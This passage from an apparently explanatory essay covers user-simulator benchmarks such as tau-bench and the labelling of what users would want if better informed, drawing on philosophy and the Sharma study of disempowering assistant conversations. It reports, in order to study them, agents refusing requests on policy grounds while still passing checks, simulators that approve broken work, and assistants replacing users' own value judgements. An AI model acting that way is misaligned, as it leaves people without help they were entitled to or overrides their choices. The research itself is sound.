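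The match also depended on who played the customer. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The study can't separate dialect from race because it recruited only these two combinations, but it shows that one simulated success rate can be about right for some customers and far too high for others. The simulated rate also varied with the model playing the customer. On all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

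In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer, covering each of the 165 tau-bench tasks three times, and tried 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to those four models' trouble following complicated instructions.

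Both studies found that simulated customers talk differently from people.

| Share of the customer's messages that | Study | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| contain "please", "thanks" or similar | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
| contain a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| contain "please", "thanks" or similar | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
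| are three words long or shorter | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number, one human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When later asked which order it was, the participant typed "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents because the simulated customer volunteers information and stays cooperative when the agent makes mistakes.

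Changing the simulator's instructions doesn't reliably fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. Politeness markers fell from 44% of its messages to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the agent's success rates moved further from its rates with human customers. When Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator only to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level.

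### Did the role-players get what they wanted?

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations that failed tau-bench's automatic check, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

This disagreement could have several causes. Participants may not have noticed that the agent changed the wrong record. The expected database may be wrong, or the agent may have found another acceptable solution. Other researchers have reported faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring. An agent can also pass the check by correctly refusing a request because of company policy, which leaves the customer without what they asked for. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, so neither the check nor the participants' verdicts can serve as the true answer.

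The participants' verdicts aren't quite first-party judgements either. Each participant read somebody else's goal a few minutes before starting, then judged whether the agent had achieved it. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people naturally introduce. But the script may account for some of it, because participants can misread or skip a line. Real customers may describe their wishes badly or forget to mention one, but they aren't working from a script that they could misread.

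Zhou and colleagues limited such mistakes by using a language model to screen the conversations and keep only those in which the participant followed the instructions well enough. This makes the comparison with simulated users fairer, since participants and simulated users were pursuing the same goal. But it also removes people who strayed from the goal, as real customers sometimes do.

### Borrowing goals from real sessions

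A test author can avoid inventing goals by taking them from people who were doing their own work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 sessions in which users and agents built things such as web apps and games. They extract a profile from each session's messages, uploads and final files, covering what the user wanted, the user's constraints and style, and when the user would stop. A simulated user then works from this profile with a different agent. The simulated user starts with the real user's opening message but can respond to whatever the new agent produces.

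The profile can't include a wish that the record doesn't show, and extraction can also add something false. If an applicant was short-tempered because the first assistant kept making mistakes, the profile may describe them as never satisfied, and the simulated applicant will then complain about good letters too.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included that error among ten faults they introduced into simulated users to test whether existing methods for evaluating simulators would detect them. Other faults included pursuing a different goal, dropping constraints, stopping early and approving broken work. Methods adapted from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of the ten. None detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' rankings. The methods' combined scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work than for unaltered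 ones.

The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed it with these gaps in mind. It assesses how simulators rank agents, how closely the overall behaviour of simulated users matches that of real users, and how well each simulated user keeps to one person's goals and constraints. None of the six simulators tested was best at all three. A simulator can match real users on average while pursuing the wrong goal in a particular conversation. For anyone studying hidden goals, pursuing the wrong goal is a more serious fault than failing to match average behaviour.

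King and Flanigan checked their own simulator and found that in 97.5% of 120 conversations, the simulated user stayed faithful to the issue, kept to its goal and didn't claim to have done things it couldn't do. This is good evidence that the simulator follows its script, but it isn't evidence that a developer who had run into the bug would have said the same things.

### What the author's knowledge leaves out

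Both tau-bench studies gave people scripts, so they compare a model playing a customer with a person playing the same customer. Neither shows how an agent would do with customers who have their own goals. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a real need.

The person who writes the opening request already knows the answer. When King and Flanigan remove details from a request, the simulated user can look up the missing facts, which are written down elsewhere. A simulated applicant who is asked "Is there anything I should keep?" can likewise name the paragraph at once, but a real applicant may not think of it until it is gone. A test with a planted goal may therefore overstate how much a clarifying question helps.

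Authors can build some kinds of confusion into a test. Sikes and Sreedharan gave their imagined humans false beliefs, and iPrefBench includes histories in which a preference has shifted, such as a traveller who used to choose window seats and now chooses the aisle. But the false beliefs were picked at random, and the traveller's current preference is settled before the task begins. In tests like these, the simulated user doesn't discover that they want something new after seeing the agent's work. An author could script a change of mind, but would have to decide when it happens and what causes it, and nobody knows either of those things about the real applicant.

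A planted goal also doesn't show how common that goal is. Suppose an author expects assistants to cut personal explanations, and so plants "keep the paragraph whole" in every cover-letter task to make the test difficult. An assistant that always cuts the paragraph scores 0%, and one that always keeps it scores 100%. With the invented shares used earlier, always cutting would suit 30% of applicants and always keeping would suit 50%. The test ranks the two assistants correctly but exaggerates the difference between them from 20 percentage points to 100.

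### What a controlled test can still establish

The case for planted goals is strongest when the claim is about the system rather than users. Suppose the request doesn't state the number of guests, nothing in Jordan's history reveals it, and the agent books a table without asking. The agent has guessed, and an unrealistic simulated user can't be the cause, because it has supplied only the opening request so far. It also doesn't matter that Jordan isn't real, because the agent would have lacked the same fact if a real person had typed the same words.

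Knowing the goal also lets a test separate asking from guessing well. In iPrefBench, Kimi K3 got about 39% of the ask-only details right although it asked about only 16% of them. A benchmark that scored only outcomes would have credited it for the lucky guesses. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 ask questions before starting, it asked about 85% of the ask-only details and got 82% right, so it seems to have used most of what it learned. Its main weakness had been failing to ask. With real users and unknown goals, it would be hard to tell whether a model had failed to ask or had failed to use the answers.

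Some evidence suggests that agents rarely ask for clarification in real tasks as well as invented ones. King and Flanigan cite a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agents' work 44% of the time, while the agents asked for clarification only 1% to 2% of the time. These figures don't show that asking would have prevented the corrections.

Whole-task scores should be interpreted more cautiously than an agent's failure to ask, because an unusually helpful simulated customer may raise a score and a low score may be the simulated customer's fault, as it was in 40% of the failed conversations that Seshadri and colleagues examined. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. If those people also work from scripts,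 their results can test the simulator but not the choice of goals. Some of them would have to bring their own cover letters to test the choice of goals as well.

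## Can the idealized reading be labelled at all?

A researcher labelling the intended reading is looking for a wish the applicant may have had while typing. The idealized reading, which is what the applicant would have wanted had they known better, is harder to find. The applicant believed in a one-page limit and never wished to leave the letter uncut, so no diary or log can contain that wish.

The label also depends on which facts we imagine the applicant knowing. If they learn only that the employer accepts two pages, they leave the letter alone. If they also learn that the person sorting applications reads only the first page, they probably want it on one page. If they then learn that the job involves night shifts they would hate, they may not send a letter at all. All three facts could be true, so a test author must decide which ones the applicant knows before asking what they would want.

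### An adviser who knows everything

The philosopher Peter Railton avoided that choice by including every fact. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the key passage from his 1986 paper "Moral Realism". Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's own psychology, circumstances and history. This idealized person, A+, makes no mistakes about how to achieve an aim. Railton then asks what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's real situation.

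It matters that A+ advises A rather than choosing for himself. A+ already knows how long the cover letter may be, so if we asked only what he wanted for himself, checking the limit would not come up, although it is the first thing the real applicant should do. This is the fallacy in the post's title. As an adviser, A+ might tell the applicant to ask about the limit before cutting anything, so the idealized label could be a question rather than a letter.

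Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Railton thinks natural facts determine what is good for a person, regardless of anyone's opinion. If Railton is right, an idealized label can be true or false even though nobody can look up the answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used a simpler case in 2004. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the helper imagining a version of Fred who knows where the diamond is, and concluding that Fred in this sense wants box B. Yudkowsky called this Fred's *volition*. His larger proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, concerned humanity as a whole, and imagined people who also thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Interpreting a single request requires only imagining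 that the user knows more. Imagining the applicant as the person they wish to be might remove the embarrassment they actually feel about three years out of work.

Fred's case is easy to label because box A has no appeal of its own. The applicant may want a one-page letter only because of the supposed limit, or may also think that short letters look confident. Knowing that the employer has no page limit settles the label only if the limit was the applicant's sole reason.

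### Six things an assistant could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six targets that people often treat as one when they say an AI system should do what we want. The right-hand column below applies them to the cover letter.

| What the assistant follows | What it might do with the letter |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Fit the text on one page, in tiny type if necessary |
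| Expressed intentions | Cut it to one legible page, as the applicant meant |
| Revealed preferences | Cut whatever the applicant has usually cut from earlier letters |
| Informed preferences | Leave it at two pages, since the employer accepts them |
| Interests | Write the letter that is best for the applicant, even if it explains a gap they would rather hide |
| Values | Refuse to invent a job that fills the gap, even if the lie would help |

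Gabriel accepts that following intentions is a great improvement on following instructions literally, but notes that people can form intentions by mistake or from bad information. Informed preferences remove some of those errors. But to identify informed preferences, someone must apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show, so observation alone is not enough. He also cites David Hume's view that a fully informed person who reasons well can still have any aim, including a harmful one.

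More information also does little to correct preferences that people have adapted to hard circumstances. An applicant whom thirty employers have turned down may want to hide the gap because they have stopped expecting fair treatment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists four kinds of preferences that can mislead an assistant: underspecified, misinformed, harmful and adaptive. Telling the applicant about the page limit addresses only the misinformed kind.

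Some researchers have tried to build the filter into software. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) suggests that methods that infer people's goals from behaviour while trying to remove cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences. Such software needs a theory of which choices are mistakes. If an applicant has always cut letters to one page, a false belief about page limits and a preference for short letters explain the habit equally well. Gabriel notes that it may be impossible to infer preferences reliably from behaviour without controversial assumptions about human rationality.

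### Can anyone be fully informed?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that defining a person's good by their fully informed preferences is unworkable. To compare possible lives fairly, the informed self would have to know what each is like from the inside. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls one of his examples. Nobody could perfectly forecast all their possible first kisses, because after experiencing many of them they could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone. Making the informed self forget each life before trying the next doesn't clearly solve this, because we would still need a way to combine verdicts from different standpoints.

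Connie Rosati made two further objections in 1995, described in a review by Norlin (1995). First, a person may not care about what their ideal adviser cares about. The adviser needs great empathy to understand how a blunt remark feels to a friend, but a person without that empathy may be unmoved by the advice, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of themselves would choose. Second, some choices are about what kind of person to become. An adviser who could appreciate both being sympathetic and attentive to others and being resolutely obtuse might have to be so changeable that they lacked a stable personality from which to prefer either life.

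Norlin replies that these arguments count only against *full* information, and not against a theory based on what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Beaulieu (1997) answers her point about personal ideals by counting those ideals among a person's motivations, so that the informed self can take them into account. Other defenders accept that the method can give wrong answers, or that it can leave two lives unranked when equally informed versions of a person would disagree. Even Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available, although they faced serious objections.

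For the cover letter, the modest version looks workable, since the applicant can learn the page limit in a few seconds and remain the same person. But without full information, someone must again choose which facts to include, and a few facts may not produce one answer. An applicant who hears that two pages are fine and then that most candidates send one might choose differently if the order were reversed.

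*On the limits of idealized values* doubts that idealizing can provide a privileged standard of what someone should want, but accepts that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value. This supports a narrower kind of label, one that corrects only such mistakes. The applicant wants a letter that the employer will accept but is wrong about what the employer accepts, so a label can correct that belief without changing the aim. A label that assumes the applicant would stop being embarrassed about the gap replaces the aim and is much harder to defend.

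### Asking again with better information

The helper in Yudkowsky's example could tell Fred where the diamond is and let him choose. A researcher could likewise tell the applicant that the employer accepts two pages, show them both versions of the letter, and ask which they want now.

The risk is that the researcher picks facts that lead to a favourite answer. David Enoch raised a similar complaint against the philosophers in 2005. If a person's desires are what make something good for them, he argued, improving those desires first looks like a way of reaching answers the theorist already had in mind. Putting fresh batteries in a watch makes sense, by contrast, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Sobel replies that the purpose of improving desires is to give people an accurate view of the options. In a fair test of someone's favourite ice cream, they cleanse their palate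 between flavours and taste them in varying orders, and nobody running the test has to know the winner beforehand. The researcher can similarly choose the facts before seeing any answers and vary the order in which applicants hear them.

The test also needs a comparison group, because people sometimes change their minds simply when asked twice. Suppose 100 applicants who wanted a cut hear about the two-page rule, and 60 now want the letter left alone. Another 100 who wanted a cut are asked again without new information, and 10 change their minds. Learning the rule then accounts for about 50 percentage points of the change. Some of the 60 would have changed their minds anyway, and the experiment can't identify which ones.

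This procedure measures what a real applicant wants after learning a particular set of facts. It works best for checkable facts, such as a page limit. Nobody can show the applicant how the employer would have reacted to a letter it never received, so any such "consequences" are forecasts, and a confident forecast can push people towards one answer.

The results can still improve a benchmark. Suppose most applicants drop the request once they know about the two-page limit. An author could then attach a job advertisement that states the limit and require the assistant to point it out. This requirement would apply to any future system and wouldn't depend on guessing which version a particular applicant would finally choose.

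### Approval now and regret later

A researcher could instead wait to see whether people regret what they did with an assistant's help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to look for such regret. The team, from Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't true to one's own values, or acting against those values.

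A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of risk:

- *Reality distortion*, for example when the assistant confirms a delusion.
- *Value judgement distortion*, when a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant.
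- *Action distortion*, when a user hands over actions or decisions that depend on their values.

More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would fail it only when the human answered "severe".

Reality distortion potential was the most common severe risk, found in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, and found them for action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In many of these, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me"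 and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

For ratings, the team used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. Part of this drop follows from the definitions, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs.

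The study didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that people approve at first and regret it later. The approving users and the regretful ones were mostly different people in different conversations. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human desire to defer to others. The ratings do show that thumbs up don't protect against these risks, and a further experiment suggests that training on preferences may not protect against them much either. The team used a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Its choices didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much.

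Counting regret also misses many cases. Sharma and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because people may regret something without returning to tell Claude. Most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, and they still rated the conversations above average. People can only regret mistakes they have discovered, so the count leaves out an applicant who never learns that two pages were allowed.

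Other people regret good decisions because they were unlucky. Suppose explaining the gap gets 20% of applicants an interview, while leaving it out gets 15%. Suppose also that half of those who get no interview regret their letter, and nobody who gets one does. Then 40% of applicants who explained the gap regret their letter, compared with 42.5% of those who left it out. The regret rates are almost the same, although one letter was clearly better. A study would need about 6,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in regret at the usual 5% significance level.

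### Letting experts write the standard

Experts often know the facts that a requester lacks, so they can write the standard before anyone tests a system. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, takes this approach in medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote the rubrics for scoring answers. The survey reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower and they were still unreliable at seeking missing context. An average score could therefore hide failures to ask a patient about something important.

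OpenAI also found that its LLM judge agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. As with other rubrics, this agreement doesn't show that informed patients would choose the same criteria. OpenAI had used language models to generate many of the conversations, so there was often no patient to ask.

In Gabriel's terms, a physician's rubric is closer to a patient's interests than to their informed preferences. These often coincide, but when they differ, an expert can be right about the facts and still write the wrong label for the idealized reading.

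Suppose recruiters write the rubric for cover letters and require every letter to explain any gap in employment. Of the 100 invented applicants from earlier sections, 70 want the gap mentioned, at full length or in a sentence, and 30 want it left out. Of those 30, 12 would change their minds if they learned that recruiters distrust unexplained gaps. The other 18 already know this, but their gaps were due to psychiatric illness, and they would rather lose some interviews than discuss it with strangers. If none of the 70 would change their minds, the requirement matches the intended reading for 70 applicants and the idealized reading, what they would want if informed, for 82. It is therefore better evidence of the idealized reading, though it matches neither reading for the remaining 18.

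### When should the expert overrule the requester?

Suppose someone asks how to settle heartburn before a flight, but the symptoms they describe suggest a heart attack. They meant to ask about antacids, but a physician's rubric would fail an answer that only recommended those, and almost anyone who survived would agree with the rubric. Gabriel's argument for serving people's interests fits this case well, because the request rests on a mistake and following it could kill the person. He also thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about which aims are rational, which makes a shared standard more feasible. Sharma and colleagues, who put great weight on users' own values, also say that immediate safety should take precedence when someone is in acute crisis.

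The objection is that such a standard is paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI system that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering them, even when this is meant to help. The 18 applicants chose privacy after weighing it against interviews, not because they were confused about recruiters. A recruiter's experience gives no special insight into how much their privacy is worth. A defender of interests can't easily dismiss this objection, because Gabriel includes autonomy among the things that make a life go well.

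Much of the conflict disappears if the rubric separates informing people from deciding for them. The recruiters could require an assistant to mention that employers often look for an explanation of a gap, and then to follow the applicant's decision. An assistant that knows about the two-page limit can return the one-page letter the applicant asked for, with a note that the original would also be acceptable. An applicant who wanted one page only because they thought that was the limit can then send the original, and one who likes short letters only has to read the extra note. The heart attack case is harder, because an assistant that gives the warning and then recommends an antacid may leave the person thinking it is safe to board.
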